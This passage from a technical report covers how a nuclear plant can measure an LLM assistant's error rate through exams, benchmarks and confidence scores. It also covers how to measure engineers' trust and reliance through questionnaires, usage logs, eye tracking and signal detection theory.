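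A short exam is also likely to fail a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the plant allows, has only a 22% chance of passing a 300-question exam that allows no errors. On a 775-question exam that allows three errors, its chance rises to about 46%. An exam that is too short can therefore lead to disuse, because the plant rejects a model that was good enough.

The cost ratio determines how low the error rate has to be. If we assume that rejecting a wrong answer costs nothing, since someone had to do that work anyway, accepting answers unchecked costs less than refusing them only when the error rate is below 1/(1 + ratio). With the invented figures for the pump's work-order summary, the ratio is under 2, so the model could be wrong about a third of the time, and a few dozen questions might be enough to test whether it meets that limit. For an operating limit with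 two independent reviewers, the ratio was 175, so the error rate must be below 0.57%, and showing that it is takes about 530 answers without an error.

If the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the ratio is 1,300 and the exam needs about 3,900 perfect answers. Very few plants could have experts prepare that many questions for one task. At these stakes, an exam can show that a model is worth using, but it can't justify accepting the model's answers without a check.

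### Why repeated questions count for less

An LLM chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can therefore get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. The team should ask each question several times, in different wordings and in separate conversations. This would have exposed the problem with Braidwood, but the team would still need to ask about other things.

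Suppose a team asks 30 questions ten times each and all 300 answers are correct. The 3/n rule seems to give an upper bound of 1%. But if the search finds the right page for a question once, it will probably find it the other nine times, so the ten answers are far from independent. A standard correction gives the number of independent answers that they are worth:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

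Here m is the number of answers per question, and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. r is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are always all correct or all wrong. At r = 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 55 independent answers, and the upper bound is 5.5%. At r = 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is 10%. An exam without errors gives no way to estimate r, so it is safest to count questions instead of answers.

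Similar questions cause the same problem. Three hundred questions about one cleanly printed manual are weak evidence of how well the model handles handwritten logs from the 1980s, and if the search index holds an obsolete version of the manual, all 300 answers may be wrong for the same reason. Spreading the questions over many documents and systems helps.

Repeats are still worthwhile because they show what kind of errors a model makes. Two models could both be right 90% of the time, with one always wrong on the same tenth of the questions and the other having a one in ten chance of error on every question. An engineer who asks the second model a question twice will often notice an error because the answers will differ. When the first model is wrong, she will get the same wrong answer both times, which may make her trust it more.

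### Why a benchmark score is no substitute

A benchmark is a published set of questions for comparing models. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) cites a public leaderboard on which GPT-4o hallucinates only 1.5% of the time. AiVA, which uses the same model, got four of the six containment pressures wrong. These results are compatible because the leaderboard tests how faithfully a model summarises a text it is given, while AiVA had to produce the pressures without retrieval. Neither result measures how well the model finds a limit in a plant's own documents.

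Nuclear benchmarks are closer to the work. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 questions written by experts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Even the best models of the time did unsatisfactorily on it. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, contains 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 are yes-or-no questions, 206 are numerical and 283 are verbal, meaning that the answer is a few words. An LLM wrote the verbal questions and some of the yes-or-no ones, people removed the bad ones, and an LLM marked the verbal answers. Models were generally good at the yes-or-no questions and much worse at the numerical ones.

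An overall score on this benchmark would be hard to interpret. A model that guessed every yes-or-no question and failed all the others would still score about 30%. More importantly, Yuchi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a model can answer without seeing any document, whereas most questions at a plant are about what a particular document says.

One of their sample questions also shows how easily an exam can go wrong. It asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kg. The true amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't specify. For fuel enriched to 3%, it is about 183 kg if the waste is 0.2% uranium-235 and about 219 kg if it is 0.3%. A good engineer would ask about the waste, but a model that did so would be marked wrong because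 the instructions require it to reply with only a number.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions or sources may be in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Mapes and colleagues faced this problem because all power uprate applications are public. They suggested working with an industry partner that could supply unpublished documents, which a plant that sets its own exam already has.

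Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon and INL plan to publish a benchmark for document search, compliance checks and technical questions because they say existing ones don't meet the industry's needs. Atomic Canyon sells a product that the benchmark could assess, so INL's role as a neutral party matters. A shared benchmark would help a utility decide which products deserve a full exam, but it can't replace that exam because it will use public documents.

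### Whether a model can flag its own errors

Even if a model is right 99 times in 100, the engineer doesn't know which answer is wrong. It would help a lot if the model's confidence were noticeably lower on its wrong answers.

The simplest check is to reword a question, ask it again and compare the answers. Lybeck and colleagues tried this on AiVA with three questions, each worded three ways. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which in their version compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It does not measure meaning, so "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog" score as very similar.

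The answers about trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, were 85 to 88% similar and all correct. For the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants, AiVA gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but no answer included a warning that the stiffness depends on temperature and falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F. The two most similar answers were 95% similar and differed only in the stiffness value, which the user had asked for.

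The last question was how stress affects the time control-room operators need to complete an action. All three answers explained that stress slows people down but left out that some kinds of acute stress speed them up and lead to more errors. Comparing the answers could not have revealed this omission because they all shared it. Agreement between answers is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a good reason to check them. The three wordings were also part of one conversation, so AiVA's earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

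Lybeck and colleagues also asked AiVA how confident it was in its answer about trash racks. It replied that it was "highly confident", and the answer was correct. We can't learn anything from this reply without knowing what the model says after a wrong answer. The researchers warn that a model can be confidently wrong.

As an LLM writes, it assigns a probability to each word or part of a word, and the average over an answer can serve as a confidence score. Cacioli tested this score by having three small open models answer 8,000 general-knowledge questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all. He treated each model as a detector of its own correct answers and measured its sensitivity, meaning how well the score separated correct answers from wrong ones.

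The area under the curve (AUC) is one measure of how well a model's confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. For the two models trained to follow instructions, the AUC on one set of 5,000 trivia questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. The scores did better than chance, but many wrong answers still had higher scores than correct ones.

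Raising the temperature improved the AUC but made the answers worse. The third model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. A plant that chose its settings for the most informative confidence score could end up with a less reliable assistant.

Cacioli also criticises the usual way of judging confidence scores, which is by their calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check.

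His own example is less convincing. He argues that Mistral separates right answers from wrong ones better than Llama 3, although it looks worse calibrated. But at the same temperature Mistral's AUC was lower (0.713 against 0.773), and his argument relies on other sensitivity estimates for Mistral that he advises treating with caution. The criticism of calibration still holds, because it follows from arithmetic.

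Several other papers, including *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), treat the problem as one of metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring one's own thinking. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy at a task from its ability to monitor that accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) examined what happens when models answer only the half of the questions on which they are most confident. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.80), but their final accuracy depended mainly on their initial accuracy.

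### What a confidence score can tell an engineer

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its confidence score has an AUC of 0.77, in the upper part of Cacioli's range. If the scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 60 of the wrong answers will also flag about 190 of the correct ones. The flags help an engineer decide what to check first, since about one in four flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in ten overall. But the 750 or so unflagged answers still include 40 wrong ones, so an engineer who accepted them all without checking would be accepting an error rate of about 5%.

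The score is probably least useful when the search has found the wrong document. The probabilities reflect how well the words fit the question and the retrieved text, so a model that copies a generic 55 psig from the wrong report could give that figure a very high probability. A user can correct that error by opening the source. Cacioli's questions involved no retrieval, and his models were much smaller than the ones plants use, so his figures shouldn't be applied to industrial work.

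If the vendor makes the model's confidence scores available, a plant could record the score with every exam answer and check whether low confidence goes with error. This would take a long exam, because a good model makes few errors. At 99% reliability, 300 questions would produce about three wrong answers, which is far too few to tell. The team would need about 3,000 questions to collect 30 wrong answers.

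## Measuring what users believe and what they do

An exam measures the model's error rate, but misuse and disuse also depend on the people who use the model. A plant can ask its engineers how much they trust the assistant, record what they do with its answers, or measure physical signals such as gaze. Nearly all the published figures for LLMs come from students or members of the public, so the figures are better evidence of how well each measure works than of how plant staff behave.

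### Building a questionnaire

The simplest questionnaire is a single question, such as "How much do you trust the assistant, from 0 to 10?" The answer depends a lot on the person's mood and how they read the question, so researchers usually ask several related questions, called items, and add up the answers. The set of items is called a scale.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, show how much work goes into building a trust scale. They defined trust and had an LLM draft 60 items from the definition. Software removed near-duplicates and items that didn't group consistently with the rest, which left 28. Ten experts then rated how relevant each item was, which reduced the list to ten. Thirty lay readers checked the wording. Finally, 385 adults in the UK filled in the scale after receiving AI advice on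 a medical case. Their responses let the researchers test whether scores correlated with related measures, such as older trust scales, and not with unrelated ones, such as how smoothly the advice read.

The PT-LLM-8 scale covers LLMs in general. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, ask people about the LLM they use most. Respondents rate from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) how far they trust it to:

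- give accurate and reliable information
- keep personal data secure
- respond fairly and without bias
- avoid harmful content
- perform well across different topics
- explain clearly how it produces its responses
- use feedback to correct errors and biases
- comply with laws and regulations

Seven of these topics come from TrustLLM, a framework for testing the models themselves. The item on laws replaces TrustLLM's "machine ethics", which the researchers thought users could not judge.

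They recruited 966 people in the UK and kept 752 after removing incomplete answers, light users and people who failed attention checks. They looked for a pattern in the answers of a random half of the remaining participants and tested it on the other half. In the first half, a single factor accounted for 64% of the variation, so people seem to answer all eight items largely from one general impression of the model.

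Psychologists call the agreement between items "reliability", which has nothing to do with the reliability of the model. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between two of them. With eight items and an average correlation of 0.55, alpha is 4.4/4.85, or about 0.91. Ordinary alpha, which Yankouskaya and colleagues report as their main figure, is 0.90. Composite reliability, which gives more weight to the items most closely tied to the common factor, is 0.91. These values are high, since Kopka and colleagues accept anything above 0.75. But alpha only shows that the items correlate with one another, and eight rewordings of one badly chosen question would probably have an even higher alpha.

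The evidence for a single factor is a little weaker than these figures suggest. In the second half of the sample, one standard index of misfit was 0.09, and researchers usually want it below 0.08. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that this index tends to be high for short scales, and they simulated 2,000 datasets in which their model was true. But 95% of the simulated values fell between about 0.05 and 0.08, below the observed 0.09.

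The choice of participants matters more for a plant. Their average age was 29, and the researchers excluded anyone who neither used an LLM almost daily nor said they relied on one significantly. The excluded people are the ones plant managers would most want to ask about disuse.

### Comparison with the older automation scale

The most cited scale in the field is the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automation in general. Kopka and colleagues criticize it because it tends to produce overly positive answers, its items form two groups (trust and distrust) instead of the intended one, and its wording isn't tailored to any particular use. For example, respondents rate whether "the system behaves in an underhanded manner", which makes little sense for a document search.

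PT-LLM-8 is closer to what LLMs do than the older survey, but its items on fairness and harmful content have little to do with whether a pump diagnosis is right. The total score can also be hard to interpret. The average in the UK sample was about 57 out of 80, and an engineer could reach 57 by giving the model full marks for accuracy and low marks for data security, or the other way round. Only the first pattern would suggest that she might accept a diagnosis unchecked. The older survey is vaguer, but it suits any automated system, so a plant could use it to compare trust in an LLM with trust in its alarms.

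Both scales cover the system as a whole, but trust can vary a lot between tasks. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and producing citations, yet their trust in its citations was the best single predictor of their overall trust. They see this as a sign of automation bias, but a simpler explanation is that a student who trusts even the citations probably trusts everything else. In either case, a plant should ask users separately about each task in the model's exam.

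Questionnaires are by far the quickest measure, since filling in eight items takes a few minutes. But validating a new one takes hundreds of respondents, which few plants have. A plant will probably have to adapt an existing scale to its own tasks, and the published validation will then no longer strictly apply.

### Why a trust score cannot show misuse or disuse

Suppose two engineers both score 60 out of 80 for trust. One uses an assistant that finds the right procedure 98 times in 100, and the other uses an assistant that names the right failure mode 80 times in 100. The first engineer may trust the assistant too little, and the second may trust it too much. The plant can't tell from the scores, even if it knows how reliable both models are, because a score of 60 out of 80 doesn't mean that an engineer expects 75% of the answers to be right.

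Asking "How many of the next 100 diagnoses do you expect to be correct?" would at least give a number in the same unit as the exam result. But an engineer who expects 95 correct diagnoses from a model that gives 80 is not misusing it if she checks each one before acting. Misuse and disuse describe how people rely on a model, so the plant also has to find out what she does with the diagnoses.

The labels and wording of some scales blur this difference. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trust-In-LLMs Index, which has two parts that later researchers describe as "closeness" and "reliance". The "reliance" part still consists of answers to a questionnaire. PT-LLM-8 is meant to measure how people judge the model's qualities rather than their willingness to rely on it, yet every item begins with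 "I trust".

### What shapes trust

A plant can interpret a score better if it knows what else affects trust. For their 2025 review, Yamani and colleagues found 41 papers in the human-factors literature and sorted them under four factors: trustworthiness (21 papers), performance (9), operator skill (5) and perceived risk (6). These counts reflect how often researchers have studied each factor, which doesn't indicate how much it matters.

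Trustworthiness and performance overlap because both include a model's reliability. The review cites a meta-analysis on AI in general, which found that people trust a system more when it performs well, but also when it has a good reputation or seems human, neither of which makes its answers correct.

The findings on skill appear to conflict. In the meta-analysis, people who were more competent with an AI system and understood it better also trusted it more. But the Edinburgh students who said they understood how LLMs work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for the other students. This may be because knowing how to use a tool raises trust, while knowing how it works makes people more careful. Respondents to the PT-LLM-8 who considered themselves competent users gave higher scores, which fits the first part of this explanation.

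In some experiments on older automation, higher perceived risk made people rely on the machine more than on human teammates, but in others it made them use the machine less. Yamani and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear work affect trust in LLMs.

The review borrows a formula from Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

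T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

T is the trust of user u in a system with characteristics s in context a. UTP, the user trust potential, is the user's general readiness to trust AI. PST, the perceived system trustworthiness, is how trustworthy the system seems to the user in that context. Two engineers with different UTPs can therefore find an assistant equally trustworthy and still trust it to different degrees.

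Here f is the rule that combines the two terms, and no one has measured it. Yamani and colleagues suggest that s could be the sum of six attributes from TrustLLM (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics), but their weights are also unknown. In an unweighted sum, excellent privacy would make up for poor accuracy, which would be absurd for a pump diagnosis. The formula therefore can't yet produce a number. Stanton and Jensen called it illustrative, and NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.

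The formula also represents only one person. In *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI*, the Future of Life Institute (2022) objected that it fits poorly when a professional uses a system on behalf of others, as a doctor does for a patient. The same problem arises in a plant, where an engineer decides whether to rely on the model but her colleagues and the plant's neighbours bear much of the risk.

### Four measures of behaviour

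Suppose an engineer answers each of 50 questions herself, sees the model's answer, and then makes her final choice. If a question asks for an estimate, such as how many days a pump bearing will last, she gives a number before and after seeing the model's.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Model answers accepted ÷ answers received | She accepts 40 of 50: 80% |
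| Checking rate | Answers checked against another source before deciding ÷ answers received | She opens the source for 15 of 50: 30% |
| Switching after advice | Changes to the model's answer ÷ cases where her first answer differed from it | She differs on 20 and switches on 10: 50% |
| Weight given to advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate) | She says 40 days, the model says 20, she settles on 25: 0.75 |

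The acceptance rate is the easiest of the four to measure if the software has an "accept" button. Otherwise, someone has to compare the model's answer with the finished document and decide how much editing still counts as acceptance. In the example, the 80% acceptance rate overstates how much the engineer depends on the model. She had already reached the same answer on 30 of the 50 questions, and when she disagreed with the model, she changed her mind only half the time.

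The checking rate can be measured by logging the sources a user opens. The log misses checks made by phoning a colleague or walking to the pump, and it counts documents the user opened but didn't read. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the user checked answers about operating limits, which are worth checking, or reports on office furniture, which aren't.

Switching gives a much better idea of the model's influence, but the user has to commit to an answer first. This takes away most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so the measure suits experiments better than daily work. It also needs many cases, because only users who initially disagree with the advice can switch to it. In a study by Kopka and colleagues, participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care, read the AI's advice and chose again. Only 146 of the 385 had initially disagreed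 with the advice.

The weight given to advice is 0 if the user ignores the model's estimate and 1 if she adopts it. The measure works only for numbers, and only when the model's estimate differs from the user's own. Even then it doesn't suit every number, because there is no sensible compromise between a design pressure of 54 psig and one of 55. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that she always moves halfway to the model's estimate, or that she adopts half of its estimates and ignores the rest.

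### Why acceptance is not proof of trust

An engineer may accept a model's answer because she already knew it, even when the question was chosen to be obscure. *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than AI-sourced snippets* (2024), an experiment at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, asked 199 US residents three questions, including which country exports the most quartz. More than 80% of people in a pilot test had failed to answer such questions. Each participant saw a ready-made answer from an "AI-assistant" and could agree with it, disagree or decline to answer. Participants earned 5 cents for a correct response and lost 5 cents for a wrong one.

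Researchers in the CSIRO experiment counted agreement with the assistant as reliance. Afterwards, 13% of participants admitted that they had already known answers, and 23% that they had looked for information elsewhere, against the instructions. So between 23% and 36% had a reason other than trust for at least some of their choices. These participants were spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the experiment could still compare reliance on an LLM's answers with reliance on Google's search snippets, and it found no significant difference. But its acceptance rates can't be read as levels of trust. The problem would be worse at a plant, because the staff are experts on the questions they ask.

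Procedures may also leave an engineer no choice. If every work package must include the assistant's summary, acceptance will be close to 100% whatever the planners think of it. A rule that someone must look up every operating limit by hand will likewise produce a high checking rate, even among people who trust the model completely.

Lack of time, like an order, can make people accept answers they doubt. An engineer whose shift is ending may accept a diagnosis she doubts, and the log will show the same click as if she had believed it. A plant can partly separate these cases by recording how much time people had and whether they could have done the task without the model. It can also take a sample of accepted answers and ask people why they accepted them.

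### Eye movements and other bodily signals

An eye tracker records where someone looks and for how long. Researchers can also measure pupil size, heart rate or skin conductance, which rises with sweating. None of these measures requires the user to report anything, and gaze data can correct a misleading log. Suppose a log shows that an engineer opened the cited work order, which researchers would count as a check. If the eye tracker shows that she looked at the text for only two seconds, she could have read only about eight words.

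It is much harder to tell why a user looked at an answer than whether she did. A long look could mean that she distrusts the answer, finds it difficult or is waiting for a phone call. Bright colours attract the eye whatever the reader believes. Pupil size also changes with light, and heart rate with effort. The studies of trust and visual scanning that Yamani and colleagues cite used older automation. One of them, which used an automated flight task, considered workload as well as trust. Workload is an obvious rival explanation in a control room, because someone who barely glances at an answer may be busy.

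These measures also cost the most per person, because each participant needs a session with calibrated equipment and an analyst has to match the recordings to what was on the screen. Safety glasses and paper drawings make this harder. Eye tracking is therefore practical for a dozen people in a simulator but not for a whole workforce. It is also largely untried for LLMs in nuclear work, although INL had an eye-movement experiment under way when the review came out.

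### Where stated trust and behaviour diverge

The clearest figures come from Kopka and colleagues' experiment with medical advice, whose participants were members of the public. Among the 146 people who initially disagreed with the AI, the correlation between stated trust and switching to its advice was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If about half of them switched, this would mean that roughly two thirds of the more trusting half switched, and one third of the less trusting half. Using a trust questionnaire to predict who switched would therefore have been wrong for about one person in three.

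The older survey by Jian and colleagues had a correlation of 0.24 with switching. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale written for a particular kind of advice explains behaviour better than a general one. This is plausible, but with 146 people the difference could be due to chance.

They also measured people's general readiness to trust technology, which is close to the "user trust potential" in the formula. This readiness correlated at 0.53 with stated trust but only 0.07 with switching. General attitude to technology seems to have affected what people said about the advice far more than whether they followed it. A plant that used such a questionnaire to decide who needs training would probably pick the wrong people.

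The correlation of 0.35 may be too low, because each person made only one decision, and a correlation with a single yes-or-no choice can't get close to 1. It may also be too high, because participants rated their trust after making their final choice, and some may have adjusted the rating to fit that choice.

People's reports of their own behaviour are not much more reliable. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used LLMs, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. But some who said they checked everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. They may not have thought of a summary as something to check, which would be a dangerous habit for a planner who reads a summary of a pump's history.

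Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Their own result is similar, since 62% of respondents check selectively or never and therefore sometimes rely on unchecked output. Neither survey shows how often this happens, and Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey responses with chat logs.

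A questionnaire can change the attitude it is meant to measure. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants apparently lost trust because of it. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

It is therefore better to log behaviour for a few weeks before handing out a questionnaire, and then to ask about the same tasks. Disagreements between the logs and the answers are worth following up in person. An engineer who reports little trust in the assistant's diagnoses but accepts nearly all of them unchecked may need more time to check them, and a course on the dangers of hallucination would help her little.

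## Comparing trust with reliability by signal detection theory

An exam gives the model's error rate, and a log gives the share of answers an engineer accepts, but comparing the two doesn't show whether she accepts the correct ones. An engineer who accepts 80% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time could be accepting every wrong answer and rejecting a quarter of the correct ones. Signal detection theory accounts for this by using both whether each answer was correct and whether she rejected it. Psychologists and statisticians developed the modern theory in the early 1950s. According to *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), it applies to any judgment made on uncertain evidence, such as whether a tone was present or whether a defendant is guilty.

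In *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, Kovesdi, Yamani, Jackson and Lin propose using signal detection theory to compare users' trust in LLMs with the models' trustworthiness in nuclear power and similar industries. The abstract calls the theory a "potential framework" and mentions no experiment. About a year earlier, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) made a similar proposal in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for people who oversee AI in high-risk work generally. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors.

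INL has since evaluated users' trust in a small nuclear language model. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) cite the proposal for that work in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*. They found that a model can do well on automated tests and still fall short in how people use and trust it, which is a good reason to measure both.

### Four possible outcomes

In signal detection, the signal is whatever the observer is trying to detect. For a plant, it is natural to treat a wrong answer as the signal and rejecting that answer as the response. Some studies, including Cacioli's, instead treat a correct answer as the signal. This reverses the meaning of several terms, so a reader comparing figures needs to know which definition each study uses.

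Suppose an engineer judges 200 answers from a diagnosis assistant, and experts have established that 40 of them are wrong. All figures in this example are invented.

| | She rejects it | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer** | 28 (hit) | 12 (miss, or wrong acceptance) | 40 |
| **Correct answer** | 24 (false alarm, or needless rejection) | 136 | 160 |

The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers she rejects, 28/40 = 0.70. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct answers she rejects, 24/160 = 0.15. She accepts the remaining answers, which are 1 − H = 0.30 of the wrong ones and 1 − F = 0.85 of the correct ones.

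The test has to include both wrong and correct answers. Wixted calls testing only one kind a surprisingly common mistake. If a plant inserted 40 wrong answers into the assistant's output and scored its engineers only on how many they caught, an engineer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Separating skill from suspicion

The theory assumes that each answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the engineer, depending on its wording, its citation and what she already knows. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the levels overlap. A design pressure given as 55 psig when it is actually 54 arouses hardly any suspicion, while a correct pressure with a faulty citation may arouse a lot. She rejects an answer when her suspicion exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

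If suspicion follows one bell curve for correct answers and another of equal width for wrong ones, two formulas describe her:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is 0, she can't tell wrong answers from correct ones at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means she needs more suspicion than the midpoint to reject an answer, so she leans towards accepting answers.

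For this engineer, z(0.70) ≈ 0.52 and z(0.15) ≈ −1.04. This gives d′ ≈ 1.56 and c ≈ +0.26, so she is fairly good at telling wrong answers from correct ones and leans slightly towards acceptance.

Her accuracy is simpler to calculate (164 right out of 200, or 82%), but it depends on both her skill and her threshold. Wixted compares two people in a memory test for faces. One correctly classifies 84% of the faces seen before and 84% of the new ones. The other correctly classifies 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, because he says "old" more readily. Their average scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2.

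### How suspicious she should be

Whether a c of +0.26 is too trusting depends on the model's reliability and on the costs. The engineer should reject an answer whenever accepting it would cost more on average. For two curves of equal width, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

β* = (correct answers ÷ wrong answers) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance)

c* = ln(β*) / d′

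β* says how much more typical of wrong answers than of correct ones a given level of suspicion must be before rejection pays. At a distance x from the midpoint, that level of suspicion is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a given wrong answer as from a given correct one. Setting e^(d′x) equal to β* and solving for x gives c*.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that the formula combines two subjects that researchers usually study separately. Economists concentrate on what each outcome is worth, while signal detection researchers focus on how hard the signal is to recognise.

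Suppose the plant has estimated that, for this task, accepting a wrong answer costs 50 times as much as rejecting a correct one. There are four correct answers for every wrong one, so β* = 4 × 1/50 = 0.08 and c* ≈ −1.62. An engineer with this threshold would reject nearly every answer that seemed even slightly doubtful.

| Policy | Wrong acceptances | Needless rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
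| Accept everything | 40 | 0 | 2,000 |
| The engineer's own (c = +0.26) | 12 | 24 | 624 |
| The best criterion (c* = −1.62) | 0.33 | 128 | 144 |
| Check everything | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The engineer's policy costs more than four times as much as the best one, so she is misusing the model. But even perfect use of the model saves only 10% compared with checking everything, so a plant might reasonably decide the tool isn't worth having for this task.

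The table also shows that the share of correct judgments can be badly misleading. At the best criterion, she would be right about only 36% of the answers, because she would reject 128 correct ones. She is right about 82% under her own policy and would be right about 80% if she accepted everything, but these are the two most expensive policies in the table.

The same formula can be used in reverse to find the assumptions that would justify her threshold. It would be ideal if a wrong acceptance were only 2.7 times as bad as a needless rejection, or if it were 50 times as bad and the model were right 98.7% of the time. She may therefore be underestimating the stakes or overestimating the model, and c doesn't distinguish between the two. Asking her how many of the next 100 answers she expects to be correct would help separate them. If she says about 80, she may not know how serious an error is,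 or she may have no time to check, in which case c reflects her workload more than her trust.

### When the model improves

Now suppose the vendor replaces the model with one that is 98% correct, so that only 4 of the 200 answers are wrong. The odds of a correct answer rise from 4 to 49, β* becomes 0.98 and c* moves to about −0.01. If d′ stays at 1.56, the costs are:

| Policy with the new model | Total cost |
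|---|---|
| Accept everything | 200 |
| Keep c = +0.26 | 89 |
| The best criterion (c* = −0.01) | 86 |
| Keep c = −1.62 | 158 |
| Check everything | 196 |

The engineer who misused the old model now has an almost ideal threshold, though she has not changed her behaviour. A colleague whose threshold was perfect for the old model now disuses the new one, with a loss of 158, mostly from rejecting about 157 correct answers. If the plant had trained everyone to be as suspicious as the old model warranted and then upgraded it without telling them, the training would now be costing the plant money.

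Users may not adjust on their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants matched their reliance to a model's reliability when they learned the true answers, but showed no significant sign of doing so otherwise. An engineer may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Announcing the new error rate may not be enough either, since people often underuse stated frequencies, according to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*. They are more sensitive to frequencies they have experienced, but at an error rate of 2%, gaining that experience takes many answers.

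The assumption that d′ stays the same may also be too optimistic. A better model may stop making absurd mistakes, such as the 600-megawatt reactor in INL's draft, but still write 55 psig where the correct value is 54. If the remaining errors are so hard to see that d′ falls to 0.5, even the best criterion gives a cost of about 159.

The totals for the two models are not directly comparable, because they leave out the work of replacing wrong answers that the engineer rejects, and the old model creates much more of this work. The fair comparison is how much each model saves relative to checking everything. The old model saves 16 at best. The new one saves 110 if its errors are as easy to notice as the old model's, but only 37 if d′ falls to 0.5. That fall would remove about two thirds of the new model's benefit, and the exam for the model alone would not reveal it.

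### When there are too few errors to measure

With 40 wrong answers and 160 correct ones, the 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.0 for d′ and about 0.0 to 0.5 for c. These intervals are wide, but they still show that her criterion is far from −1.62.

The new model gives four wrong answers in 200, so H can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If she rejects all four, z(1) is infinite and the formulas fail. Wixted recommends replacing a hit rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers.

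Either correction gives a finite d′, but its value then depends on the length of the test. If an engineer rejects every wrong answer and 15% of the correct ones, Wixted's correction gives her a d′ of 2.2 on a test with four wrong answers and 3.3 on a test with 40. Wixted warns that many extreme rates are a sign of a poor test, which the team should redesign.

Collecting 40 genuine errors from the new model would take about 2,000 answers. Seeding errors is quicker, but it raises the share of wrong answers. An engineer who notices this may become more suspicious in the test than she is at work, so her measured c may be too low.

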